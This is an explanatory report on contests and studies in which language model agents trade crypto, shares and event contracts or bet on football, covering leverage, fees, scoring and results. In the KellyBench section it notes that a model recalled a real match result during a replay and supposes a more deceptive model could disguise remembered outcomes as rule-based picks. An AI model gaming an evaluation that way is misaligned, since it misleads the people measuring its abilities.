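# What live trading and betting contests show about the judgment of language model agents

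## How does a language model trade or bet on its own?

A language model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that software runs repeatedly and that takes actions without a person approving each one. In trading and betting, the actions are orders, such as buying bitcoin, selling contracts or putting £50 on a draw. Since late 2025, companies and university groups have given such agents real or simulated money to trade cryptocurrencies, shares, currencies and event contracts, and to bet on football matches. In Alpha Arena, one of the best-known contests, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in October 2025.

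A language model by itself only produces text. It has no account and no access to today's prices. The software around the model, called the harness, provides both, along with the prompt, other data, any tools such as web search, the limits on what the agent may do and the connection to the exchange.

### One decision from start to finish

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* gives the full record of one trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every two or three minutes, the harness sent each model standing instructions on expected fees, position sizing and answer format, along with recent prices of six cryptocurrencies, standard indicators computed from those prices, and the state of the model's account. The models received no news. At 10:10 New York time on 19 October 2025, Claude's account stood at $10,258.87, with $8,308.94 of that free and one open position, in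 the token XRP.

The model wrote an analysis and returned a short structured answer with a confidence of 0.72. The plan was to buy 0.62 bitcoin at 20x leverage, take the profit at $111,000, cut the loss at $106,361, and drop the plan if a certain momentum indicator fell back below 40. The software turned this into an order on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. The order filled at $108,026, creating a position of about $67,000, more than six times the total value of the account.

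Later prompts listed the new position with its running profit and exit plan, the only record the models had in that season of their earlier decisions. Over 15 hours and 44 minutes, Claude received fresh data 443 times and answered "hold" each time. Then bitcoin crossed $111,000 and the exit order closed the trade automatically. At that price the profit is about $1,840 before fees.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on markets for real-world events, with a cycle every 15 to 45 minutes. In each cycle, the software first fetches new prices and pays out contracts whose events have resolved. The agent can then search the web and keep notes for later cycles before placing any orders. The software blocks any order that the account cannot pay for, or that would put more than 15% of the account's value into a single market.

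Most turns of such a loop end without a trade. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,596 executed orders in 231,638 turns by a fleet of user-created agents between June and August 2026. Things can also go wrong after the model has answered. In one 48-hour window in the same fleet, a software error left 24 of 35 newly opened positions without their intended protective exit orders. The model's judgement did not cause the error, but any resulting loss would still count against the agent.

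### Perpetual futures, leverage and liquidation

Claude bought a bitcoin perpetual future rather than bitcoin itself. A perpetual future is a contract that tracks the price of an asset and has no expiry date. Traders go long if they expect the price to rise and short if they expect it to fall. An ordinary future's price converges on the asset's price as the expiry date approaches, but a perpetual future needs another way to stay close to it. FIA's *Perpetual futures contracts* (2025), an explainer from the futures industry's trade body, describes the usual solution, which is a set of payments between traders called funding. When the contract trades above the asset's current price, the longs pay the shorts, and when it trades below, the shorts pay the longs.

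Leverage, the size of a position divided by the money put up for it, is both the attraction and the danger. Suppose an agent puts up $1,000 at tenfold leverage to bet that a coin priced at $100 will rise. Its position is 100 coins, worth $10,000. If the coin rises 5%, the agent gains $500, half its stake, and if the coin falls 5%, it loses the same amount.

A fall of 10% would use up the whole $1,000, but the exchange steps in earlier. Under the rules in Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*, a minimum amount, the maintenance margin, must stay behind every position, between 1.25% and 16.7% of its value depending on the asset. Take 2.5%, so $250 at the start. If nothing but the $1,000 backs this long position, the formula is:

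liquidation price = entry price − (money put up − maintenance margin) ÷ coins held ÷ (1 − maintenance rate)

With the numbers above, that is $100 − ($1,000 − $250) ÷ 100 ÷ 0.975 = $92.31, so a fall of 7.7% triggers liquidation, the forced closing of the position. About $231 of the original $1,000 is left, which the trader keeps if the exchange can close the position on the open market but loses if a backstop fund has to take over the position. With the same $1,000 at twentyfold leverage, a fall of just 2.6% triggers liquidation. Bitcoin's price moved by more than that during Claude's trade, but it happened to move up.

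Leverage also multiplies costs, because the exchange charges them on the whole position. With a hypothetical fee of 0.05% on entry and again on exit, a trader who puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 position would pay $10, or 1% of the money put up. Funding is an additional charge. The base rate in Hyperliquid's *Funding* is 0.00125% an hour, which the holder of a long position pays when the contract trades close to the asset's price. For this position, that is $3 a day.

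### Event contracts and sports odds

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event happens. Contracts on Kalshi, a licensed American exchange, pay $1. A "Yes" contract bought at 40 cents earns 60 cents if the event happens and loses 40 cents if it does not. Before fees, the purchase breaks even on average if the event has a 40% chance, so people read the price as a probability. A trader's edge is the gap between the true probability and the one implied by the price. If an agent estimates the chance at 50%, its estimated edge is ten percentage points.

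Fees reduce that gap. An early fee table that Kalshi filed with the US derivatives regulator shows a charge of $1.68 on 100 contracts at 40 cents. The buyer pays $41.68 in all, so the event must have a chance of nearly 42% for the bet to break even. According to *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), the formula behind the table, 0.07 × contracts × price × (1 − price), still applied in April 2025. It applied only to takers, the traders who accept an existing offer, and not to makers, who post an offer and wait. An agent that offers to buy at 38 cents may get a better price, or may find no seller. Kalshi's *Fees* now lists charges for makers in some markets too.

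An agent can close its position before the event is decided. If it bought Yes at 40 cents, it can later buy No at 45, and the exchange will redeem the pair for $1, leaving a profit of 15 cents before fees. The price is also an imperfect estimate of the event's probability. Bürgi and colleagues examined more than 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025 and found them informative overall, but unlikely events were overpriced, and buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money.

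Bookmakers express the same kind of information as odds. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) explains that a winning bet at decimal odds returns the stake multiplied by the odds, so £10 at odds of 2 returns £20. One divided by the odds gives the implied probability. If a bookmaker offered odds of 1.90 on a home win, 3.50 on a draw and 4.15 on an away win, the implied probabilities would be 52.6%, 28.6% and 24.1%. These add up to 105.3%, and the excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin.

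*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) divides each figure by their sum to get probabilities that add up to 100%, which puts the home win at 50%. A bettor who agrees with that estimate and backs the home side gets back, on average, 95 pence for every pound staked (0.50 × 1.90). To make a profit, an agent has to improve on the bookmaker's probabilities by enough to more than recover the five pence loss.

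### Real money, paper trading and replay

In real-money trading, an agent's orders go to an exchange with actual capital behind them. The agent pays fees and faces slippage, the difference between the price in the prompt and the price it gets. Some of its orders never fill. In Nof1's early development runs, trading costs dominated profit and loss because the agents kept taking tiny gains that the fees wiped out. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer and larger positions, so the agents' behaviour in the contest was partly a product of the harness.

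Paper trading uses live prices but simulated orders. It is cheap enough for one operator to run hundreds of agents, and the future is as unknown as in live trading. But it leaves out some of the difficulties of trading on a real exchange. Zhang and colleagues report that the exchange often rejected their live agents' orders because there was no counterparty, while every paper order went through. The paper accounts that Barton and colleagues studied had no slippage and paid no funding, and the simulator liquidated positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have. These differences tend to make an agent's results look better, though leaving out funding can also make them look worse, since the side that receives funding earns income from it.

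A replay, or backtest, runs the agent through past data, revealed step by step. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) replays the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. On each matchday the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds, writes and runs its own prediction code, and places its bets. The environment then settles the bets and provides the new results and player statistics. A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls. A replay has a great advantage over a live market because it can be repeated. The same model can play the same season five times, and a rival model can play it under identical conditions.

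The main weakness is that the model may have read the results during training. Grady and colleagues found an example in GPT-5.4's transcripts. Before a match between Burnley and Manchester City, it wrote in its reasoning that City had won 3–0, but then followed its statistical model anyway. The instructions required a rules-based strategy and threatened to ban any agent that departed from one, and Grady and colleagues judge from the transcripts that the agents complied. They concede that a more deceptive model could present a remembered result as a recommendation of its rules. A model could also benefit without remembering any single score. The season averaged 3.28 goals a match, against a historical average of 2.67, and high-scoring seasons have fewer draws, so a model that remembered only that scoring was high could bet against draws at a profit.

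An agent shown only documents from before the simulated date can still remember what happened afterward, because the memory is in the model itself. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that removing company names still leaves clues about the episode, and that a model that fails to recall a price when asked may still have learned it. Testing only on dates after the model's training ended is better, but it limits the test to market conditions since then.

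Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 75 papers with a trading test and found that 51% deducted no trading costs. Only six used live or forward evaluation. In 51 of the papers, the test period might have overlapped with the model's training data, and 50 of those did nothing to control for it. A profitable backtest from this literature is weak evidence unless the paper explains how it handled trading costs and possible overlap with training data.

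### What the scores mean

Return is the gain or loss as a percentage of the starting money. The result depends on whether it includes open positions, and at what price. Zhang and colleagues value a contract at what the agent could sell it for immediately, so an agent that buys at 50 cents when the best bid is 48 shows a loss at once.

Drawdown is the fall from an account's highest value to a later low. An account that goes from $10,000 to $12,000, down to $9,000 and back up to $10,500 has a return of 5% and a maximum drawdown of 25%. The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to volatility, by dividing the average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of returns. An agent that earns 1% a month above that rate, with a standard deviation of 4%, has a monthly ratio of 0.25, or about 0.87 a year (multiply by the square root of 12). If the standard deviation doubles, the ratio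 halves. Trading costs can lower the ratio by as much. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of one trading system whose Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after, although they could not reconstruct the figures from what was published.

Win rate is the share of closed trades that made money, and it is easy to misread. Suppose an agent closes ten trades, earning $50 on each of eight and losing $250 on each of the other two. Its win rate is 80%, but it has lost $100 before fees. With wins and losses of those sizes, it would have to win more than 83% of its trades to make a profit. This happens when an agent takes profits quickly but lets losses grow, or when it buys contracts at 90 cents, where it takes nine wins to cover one loss.

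A version of Grok 4.20 traded real money on the prediction market Polymarket between 9 February and 9 March 2026. It won 71.4% of its settled positions but finished down 1.85%. GLM-4.7 lost only 0.09% over the same period, although it won just 10.5% of its settled positions.

Two further measures, the Brier score and calibration, apply to forecasts and do not involve money. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability should happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still useless.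 If 45% of home teams win over a season, a forecaster who gives every home team a 45% chance is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the likely winners from the likely losers.

Even a good forecaster can lose money, because making a profit depends on being closer to the truth than the price is. Grady and colleagues point out that a model more accurate than the public on average can still go broke if it misjudges its edge on some bets. The model must also decide how much to stake on a given edge. The standard rule for this is the Kelly criterion, which maximises the long-run growth of the money available.

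### Why test models in markets?

People run live trading and betting contests largely because they are dissatisfied with ordinary benchmarks. Most benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, and Nof1 complains that these soon end up in the training data, after which a high score may show only memory. A model can't have memorised next week's bitcoin price. A contract also either pays or doesn't, so no human or AI judge has to grade the answer. Zhang and colleagues add that a price already reflects the crowd's opinion, so an agent can't profit by repeating the consensus. Bad decisions also lose money for whoever funded the account, so an agent can't hide them behind a plausible explanation.

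Not all of this holds for every test. In a replay of past events, the model may remember what happened, and paper trading puts no real money at risk. Even an objective outcome may depend a good deal on luck.

The logs are often more informative than the final balance because they can include each prompt, the model's reasoning, its stated confidence and the size of its order. Researchers can use them to study four behaviours. Position sizing is how much an agent stakes, given the edge it thinks it has and the risk it takes. Overconfidence is stating a higher probability or stronger conviction than the results support. Herding is many agents taking the same position at about the same time, whether they copy one another or respond alike to the same data. Sensitivity to wording is changing a trade when the prompt changes but provides no new information about the market. These behaviours can compound.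 Nof1's prompt tied the size of a position to the confidence the model reported, so a model that overstated its confidence would also stake too much.

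## Have agents made money in financial markets?

Agents have mostly lost money in the public tests held since October 2025, though a few finished well ahead. The account that most clearly beat the stock market ran without its language model. The tests differ in market, leverage, trading costs and whether the money was real, so a 10% gain in one is not equivalent to a 10% gain in another.

### Alpha Arena, Season 1

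Season 1 of Alpha Arena ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Nof1 entered two Chinese models, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1, and four American ones: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each had $10,000 in real money to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin, ether and dogecoin. All six models received the same prompt and data, and they could go long, go short, hold or close. Their goal was to maximize profit. Each prompt also showed the account's Sharpe ratio so far, to discourage reckless trading. Nof1 did not expect any of the models to do well.

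Four of the six models lost money, but reports differ on how much. The profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* imply one set of final balances, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) gives another.

| Model | Final balance (Protos) | Final balance (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
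| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The Protos figures are better supported than ForkLog's. The organisers' announcement, as reported in Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, put GPT-5's loss at more than 62%. Protos reported a 62.7% loss, while ForkLog's balance implies 58.7%. A Chinese review of the contest, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (November 2026), gives percentages that agree with Protos for all six models. ForkLog attributes its balances to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, but adds that the contest's website showed lower ones. The two sets may have been recorded at different times, since leveraged accounts can change value quickly. In both sets, the six accounts together lost between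 28% and 30% of their $60,000.

The final balances don't show how much the accounts swung. By 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, but a week later DeepSeek had lost almost all of its gain. Claude's account stood at $12,296 on 20 October, just before its profitable bitcoin trade closed, and ended the season 44% below that.

The number of trades varied just as widely. Gemini made 238, Qwen 43 and Claude 38. Protos puts the win rates of all six between 25% and 30%, so Qwen profited because it gained more on its winning trades than it lost on its losing ones, not because it won much more often than the others. Qwen also paid the most in fees, $1,654, or about $38 a trade, compared with less than $6 a trade for Gemini. Since fees rise with position size, Qwen was evidently making few but very large bets. Sina reasonably blames Gemini's constant repositioning for part of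 its decline, but its fees of $1,331 account for less than a quarter of its $5,671 loss. Most of the rest must have come from prices moving against it.

The season is weak evidence of trading skill. Each model had one account for 17 days, and Sina notes that the contest had no bitcoin benchmark, so the returns reflect both the models' decisions and movements in the crypto market. Even Qwen's 22% return may have been luck. In *Zero alpha*, the blogger magnusross (2025) simulated accounts that traded at random, and their values followed paths much like those of the models' accounts.

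The task was also unusual for a language model. Azhang said that Nof1 had made it hard on purpose by giving the models only long series of numbers, which language models handle badly. The losses therefore do not show how the same models would have done with news, company accounts or the ability to write code to analyse the data.

### Season 1.5 and the wait for Season 2

Nof1's next contest, Season 1.5, began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models took part, with Kimi K2 among the additions. According to Sina, they now traded tokens that track the Nasdaq-100 index and the share prices of six US technology companies, including Tesla and Nvidia. These tokens differ from ordinary shares in their liquidity and settlement rules. Each model received $10,000 in each of four parallel contests, which had different prompts and leverage rules, for a total of 32 accounts and $320,000.

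Together the accounts lost about a third of their money, and only six of the 32 made a profit, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by ThinkAdvisor (2026). That loss is slightly worse than the Season 1 average, even though Nof1 had advertised "tons of new data" in its launch announcement (ForkLog, *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*). The assets and leverage rules had also changed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the data helped.

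Grok 4.20 did best. It gained 34.59% in the contest where models could see their rivals' results, and 12.11% across all four of its accounts. With equal stakes, its other three accounts gained about 4.6% on average, so its success did not rest entirely on one account. But it could have come first among the eight models by chance, since the contest lasted only two weeks.

Qwen made 43 trades when it won Season 1 but 1,418 in this contest, compared with 158 for Grok 4.20. Its patience in Season 1 did not predict how often it would trade here, although the new market and prompt may explain the change as well as anything in the model.

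Azhang concluded from the two contests that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves," and said in the same interview that they need a sophisticated harness and data platform to have a chance. Nof1 intends to sell roughly that kind of system to retail traders. SUI Group, which co-led a $15 million investment in Nof1 in 2026, goes further and says in its press release that the contests validated the company's thesis that today's models need purpose-built training and infrastructure. The losses are compatible with that thesis, but they are just as compatible with the possibility that the prices contained nothing for any model to exploit. In that case, better infrastructure would lower the costs but not produce a profit.

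Season 2, which had not begun by 27 November 2026, might help decide between these explanations. SUI Group says that Nof1 will develop its own models for it and give them web search, more time to reason and the ability to take several steps before trading. Sina says that Nof1 also plans longer runs and, unlike in the earlier contests, comparisons with buying and holding and with simple momentum rules.

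Alpha Arena's results are fairly typical. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 contests in which AI models trade or forecast markets. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model was profitable in only two. Almost any contest can therefore produce a headline about a winning model, even though someone who chose a model beforehand would usually have lost money.

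### Do better chatbots trade better?

If trading draws on the same abilities as other tasks, the models that score highest on ordinary benchmarks should earn the most. University groups have tested this with more models than Nof1 used.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 days on live prices and news. The agents traded in two simulated markets, one with 15 large US shares and the other with ten Polymarket contracts on questions such as whether the US would enter a recession in 2025. At each step, the agent sees its holdings, the latest prices and summaries of recent news, then chooses what percentage of its account to hold in each asset. If 40% of a $10,000 account is in Apple and the agent asks for 50%, the software buys another $1,000 of Apple. The agent can keep cash but can't borrow or sell short, so it can't lose money as fast as the leveraged accounts in Alpha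 Arena did. The formula for the account's value deducts no fees and assumes every trade goes through at the observed price, which favours agents that trade a lot.

Yu and colleagues found that models with higher scores on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by which answers users prefer, did not necessarily get better trading results. They also found that the models had distinct portfolio styles and took different amounts of risk, and that some made good use of live news and prices.

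The missing correlation with LMArena rankings may mean that the qualities people like in a chatbot's answers are of little use in a market. But over 50 days, a portfolio's return also depends heavily on which shares happened to rise, and if most of the differences between models were noise, no ranking would have predicted them. We can't tell from one short period whether the skill doesn't transfer to trading or the returns were too noisy to show that it does.

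A currency-trading test at the University of Hong Kong had a similar result with newer models. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), published on 14 July, covers six weeks of trading by ten agents, starting that April. Each agent had $100,000 and the same tools, data and leverage settings. They could trade major currency pairs, such as the euro against the dollar, as well as the S&P index and precious metals. The school calls this live trading but does not say whether the capital was real.

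Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9%, the best result, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1%, the worst. Kimi K2.5 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite also finished near the top, GPT-5.4 and a GLM model roughly broke even, and Claude Opus 4.6 and a MiniMax model lost more. One passage of the announcement lists Kimi's return as the strongest, which contradicts the headline figure for Qwen. The school gives no benchmark, such as the return on holding dollars or the S&P index. It says the results did not fully match its earlier rankings of the models' reasoning.

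Frequent trading did not bring better returns here either. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each made more than 1,000 trades, while Qwen, Kimi and Seed made between 500 and 800. DeepSeek and Gemini also used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns. This is only a loose pattern, since it comes from ten models over one six-week period, and the agents that traded most may have done badly for some other reason.

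An agent's harness may affect its trading results more than its underlying model does. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, 2025) presents Agent Market Arena, in which several agent designs, each run with several models, trade crypto and shares in real time. The designs ranged from cautious to aggressive in their behavior, but changing the model within a design made less difference to the results. This comparison is more informative than a contest with one fixed harness, which can rank models but can't show how much the ranking would change with a different prompt or set of tools.

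Barton and colleagues found even less difference between models. In June 2026 they gave Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen 3.7 the same 416 situations that their agents had faced in production. They scored each decision by how far it fell short of the best achievable result. The three models' average shortfalls were all between 2.63% and 2.65%, a difference well within the margin of error. Running all 416 cases cost $8.25 with Qwen 3.7 Plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5. This suggests that, for short-term crypto trades in this particular harness, the model that cost about 25 times as much didn't make measurably better decisions. But the test was a replay over seven days of market data, so it doesn't show that the models would earn the same in live trading.

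### Two fleets with thousands of agents

The results of contests with six or ten accounts depend heavily on chance. Barton and colleagues have records that outsiders lack, covering far more accounts, because they work for DX Research Group (DXRG), which built and runs the two platforms they studied. They also have a commercial interest in the results, though their findings on profit, at least, are unfavorable to their own product.

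The earlier platform, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Its users put real ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, into 3,505 accounts, each with its own agent. Every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B. About every five minutes, each agent could buy, sell or do nothing in a market of 12 memecoins, tokens that have no underlying business and whose prices depend on attention. Users steered their agents with written instructions and five sliders for settings such as risk and trade size.

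The median account returned 0.492 times its stake, so a typical user lost about half. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit.

The rules made losses hard to avoid. Each purchase or sale incurred a 2.3% fee, which Barton and colleagues describe as deliberately adversarial. Buying a token and selling it again at an unchanged price leaves 95.5% of the money (0.977 × 0.977), and after 15 such round trips with the whole account, half of the money is gone. The agents carried out about 300,000 actions on the blockchain, or some 87 for each active account, although most of these may not have involved the whole balance. The platform also periodically eliminated the weakest token. A 50% loss under these rules is therefore weaker evidence about an agent's judgement than the same loss would be on an exchange with low fees.

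Users deposited 4,984 ether and withdrew 4,589, or 92% as much. This seems to contradict the median, since the typical account lost half.

Both can be true, because every account has the same weight in the median, while larger accounts weigh more in the total. Suppose nine users deposit 1 ether each and get back 0.49, and a tenth deposits 50 and gets back 49.9. The median return is 0.49, but together the ten users get back 54.31 of the 59 ether they deposited, which is also 92%. In the real data, the larger accounts must have kept much more of their money than the typical account did, or a good part of the deposits must have gone back to users without being traded much. Ether that users withdrew and deposited again could also raise the percentage, if the totals count it twice. Barton and colleagues do not break the figures down by account size, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributes.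 Still, the fleet as a whole did not lose half its money, and most of its users did worse than the total suggests.

DXRG's second platform, DXAP, did not charge the 2.3% fee, but its agents still lost money. It opened on 8 June 2026. By 15 August, users had created 500 to 599 agents, depending on how they are counted, with 91 to 117 active at the same time. They traded about 100 perpetual futures at Hyperliquid's live prices. Most had simulated accounts of $10,000, while six users traded small amounts of real money. Nearly all the active agents ran on Qwen 3.7 Plus.

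Between 8 June and 26 July, the fleet's closed trades lost $217,000 after a fee of 0.055% on each purchase or sale. Most of that was simulated money. The loss averages very roughly $400 for every agent ever created, or 4% of a starting account. Fees made up about a third of it, and without them the loss would have been $148,000. Real accounts would probably have done worse, because the simulator was lenient.

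Barton and colleagues split the agents by eight styles of strategy, six prompt templates and nine groups of users, and found no group with returns reliably above zero. They also recalculated 6,400 closed positions under 16 fixed exit rules, such as selling automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. Many of the rules beat the agents' own exits, but none made a profit. The best lost about 0.1% per position, with a margin of error that reached just above zero. Better exits would have reduced the losses, but the agents were also not choosing trades with a reliable advantage. Their leverage, which stayed about the same in calm and volatile markets, added to the losses. Human traders on the same exchange had better results over a comparable period.

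### A paper account that beat the S&P 500

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. Its paper-trading account started with $100,000 on 11 March 2026 and had gained 34.5% by 28 August. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 14.4% over the same period. The account's record comes from the broker, covers more than five months and has a proper benchmark, so in several respects it is better evidence than the Alpha Arena results.

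The gain came from fixed rules, not from a language model. In the full design, two agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 read the news. One scores the mood around each company, and the other assesses the economy. Ordinary software then combines their assessments with numerical data, picks the stocks and decides how much cash to hold. If a model's answer is missing or unusable, the software uses fixed rules that need no model. The account ran on these fallback rules for the whole recorded period.

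The account made its money with a momentum strategy, which buys whatever has recently risen most. The software ranked about 160 stocks by their gains over the past one and three months and aimed to hold the top ten, with no more than 25% of the account in any of them. Such a portfolio can rise much faster than the index while its stocks keep gaining, but it can also fall much faster. The account's maximum drawdown was 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for the index fund. Most of its advantage came from strong gains in the spring, many of which it lost in the summer. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return for the risk taken, was lower than the fund's.

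Jia and colleagues then used replays to test what the language model would have added. They ran three versions of the system over nearly the same period: one with only the fallback rules, one that used the models' scores, and one that also let the economic agent decide how much cash to hold. All three returned between 55.5% and 58.7%. The third version returned the most, but its economic agent made the same recommendation on nearly every date, which meant holding 5% in cash. A rule that always held 5% in cash and never called a model returned almost as much. The differences between the versions were well within the margin of error.

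The replays are not reliable evidence of even higher profits. Over the dates they shared, the original replay finished 25.8 percentage points ahead of the real paper account. Part of the gap arose because the paper account kept remnants of old positions and had a period when no orders went through. The replay also sometimes gave the software prices from later in the day and then let it buy at that morning's opening price. A simulation error of this size is far larger than the three-point difference between the versions with and without a model.

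The design gave the company-news agent little chance to affect the portfolio. Momentum alone determined which stocks the software bought. Their weights also depended almost entirely on momentum, which had a coefficient of 0.95, against 0.05 for a composite of other signals. The news score made up only about 15% of that composite. The system would have had trouble profiting from Claude's reading of the news even if that reading had been good, so the study doesn't show that it was worthless.

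### Successes that public tests could miss

The public record may understate what agents can do. Moran points out that the agents in these contests have limited access to proprietary research and worse execution than professional traders. He expects the same agent would perform better inside a high-end hedge fund. That is plausible because lower costs help any strategy, but a fund with excellent data and execution might also do better without the agent. To credit the agent, one would have to compare the fund's results with and without it, as Jia and colleagues did in their replays.

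Models have done better on narrower financial tasks. Intelligent Alpha, a firm that runs a fund driven by language models, publishes a benchmark in which ten models read company filings, analysts' forecasts and transcripts, and can make up to ten web searches. ThinkAdvisor reports that in the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time, the best result so far. Doug Clinton, who runs the firm, says the models tend to improve with each release. But an accurate earnings forecast makes money only if the share price doesn't already reflect it, and the benchmark doesn't test that.

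Secrecy is harder to rule out as a reason for the lack of public successes. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he tracks had shown a lasting edge, and added that when such strategies begin to work, outsiders "will not hear about it for a while". A trader with a profitable agent has good reason to keep it private, because rivals who copied the strategy would compete away the profit. But if traders do keep profitable agents private, public successes could be missing whether there were many private ones or none.

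## Have agents made money betting on events and sport?

Agents have mostly lost money betting on events too. In Prediction Arena, all six models that traded real money on the prediction market Kalshi lost between 16% and 31%. Three of four models made a profit betting virtual money on the 2026 World Cup, but backing the bookmaker's favourite in every match would have made more. Some newer models' forecasts are more accurate than market prices, but the real-money tests of those forecasts have been tiny.

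### Six models on Kalshi

From 12 January to 9 March 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi. The agents could trade in 29 series of markets that the organisers had picked, on subjects such as the S&P 500, bitcoin, the Oscars, the Super Bowl and the daily high temperature in New York. The prompt told them to trade only when they expected a profit after fees.

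| Model | Return | Trades | Maximum drawdown | Settled positions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 16.3% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | 424 | 30.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 18.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 30.8% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 30.8% | 15.4% |

Together the accounts lost $14,368 of their $60,000, or 24%. That is close to the loss in the first season of Alpha Arena, although these agents had no leverage and lost the money over eight weeks. The maximum drawdown of 18.4% reported for GPT-5.2 must be wrong or cover only part of the contest, because its account ended 20.5% below where it started.

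The contest was largely a test of weather forecasting. Only five of the 29 series were about the weather, but they made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. Grok 4.20 won 53% of its weather positions and Grok 4.1 Fast won 16%. The losses are therefore much better evidence about betting on tomorrow's temperature than about betting on other subjects, such as politics. Even Claude, whose settled positions covered the widest range of subjects, had only 15 on politics. The amount of research an agent did had no clear relation to its results, and Claude, which processed the most text per cycle, finished fourth.

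Grok 4.20 was the only model to be well ahead at any point. After 17 days of correct predictions on weather and financial markets, its account reached $11,555 on 6 February. Five days later, the account fell 9% in a little over five hours because several related bets lost at once. The software's limit of 15% of the account per market couldn't prevent this because it applied to each market separately, even when bets were likely to lose together.

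### Why did the same models lose less on Polymarket?

Between 9 February and 9 March, the six models also traded with real money on Polymarket, where they searched the whole exchange and chose their own markets. They lost 1.1% on average. Zhang and colleagues put the average loss on Kalshi over the same four weeks at 22.6%.

That Kalshi figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. The accounts were down 13.8% on average by 14 February and finished down 24%, so they lost about 12% of their remaining value after that date. To lose 22.6% over the four weeks, they would have had to lose roughly another 12% between 9 and 14 February. The largest single-session loss by any account in the contest was Grok 4.20's 9%, so an average loss of 12% in five days seems unlikely. The 22.6% may instead be roughly the loss over the full eight weeks. But even a 12% loss is about ten times the loss on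 Polymarket, and the gap has several possible causes.

One possible explanation is that the agents chose better markets when they had more to choose from. An agent that is good at reading news could look for questions that news reports help to answer, rather than bet on temperatures. But the agents on Kalshi didn't have to bet on temperatures either, because they could have kept their money in cash.

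In a small experiment, selecting trades more carefully reduced an agent's losses but did not produce a profit. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 58 trades that its own Polymarket agent had proposed and replayed them under different rules, without changing the forecasts. With $10 on each, the 58 trades lost 10.7%. After a filter removed 16 for reasons such as low confidence, old prices or too few offers in the market, the remaining 42 lost 4.7%.

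Another possibility is that Polymarket's prices were easier to beat. Zhang and colleagues say they can't separate this explanation from better selection. To separate the two, they would need to give the agents the same events on both exchanges, so that only prices and trading costs differed.

The agents may also have bet less. An agent that stakes 5% of its account and loses a quarter of that money has bet very badly, but its account falls by only 1.25%. On Polymarket the six agents made 481 trades in four weeks, about 17 a day, compared with 51 a day over the whole contest on Kalshi. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades, and its return of zero was the best of the six. The other five lost 1.4% on average.

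Trading a third as often would not alone make losses ten times smaller, so the agents must also have staked less per trade or lost a smaller share of their stakes. The Polymarket results include the number of trades for each model but not the sums staked, so either is possible. The small loss on Polymarket is therefore weak evidence that the agents bet better there.

Grok 4.20 had the highest win rate in the contest, 71.4% on Polymarket, but still lost 1.85%. That rate is based on very few bets. Grok made only 18 trades, so it must have won either five bets out of seven or ten out of 14. An agent can win this often and still lose money if it buys at high prices. For example, an agent that buys seven contracts at 80 cents each and wins five of them spends $5.60 and gets back $5, a loss of 10.7%. The win rate also leaves out positions that the agent sold early or still holds. On Kalshi, GLM-4.7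 won less than a third of its settled positions but lost the least money.

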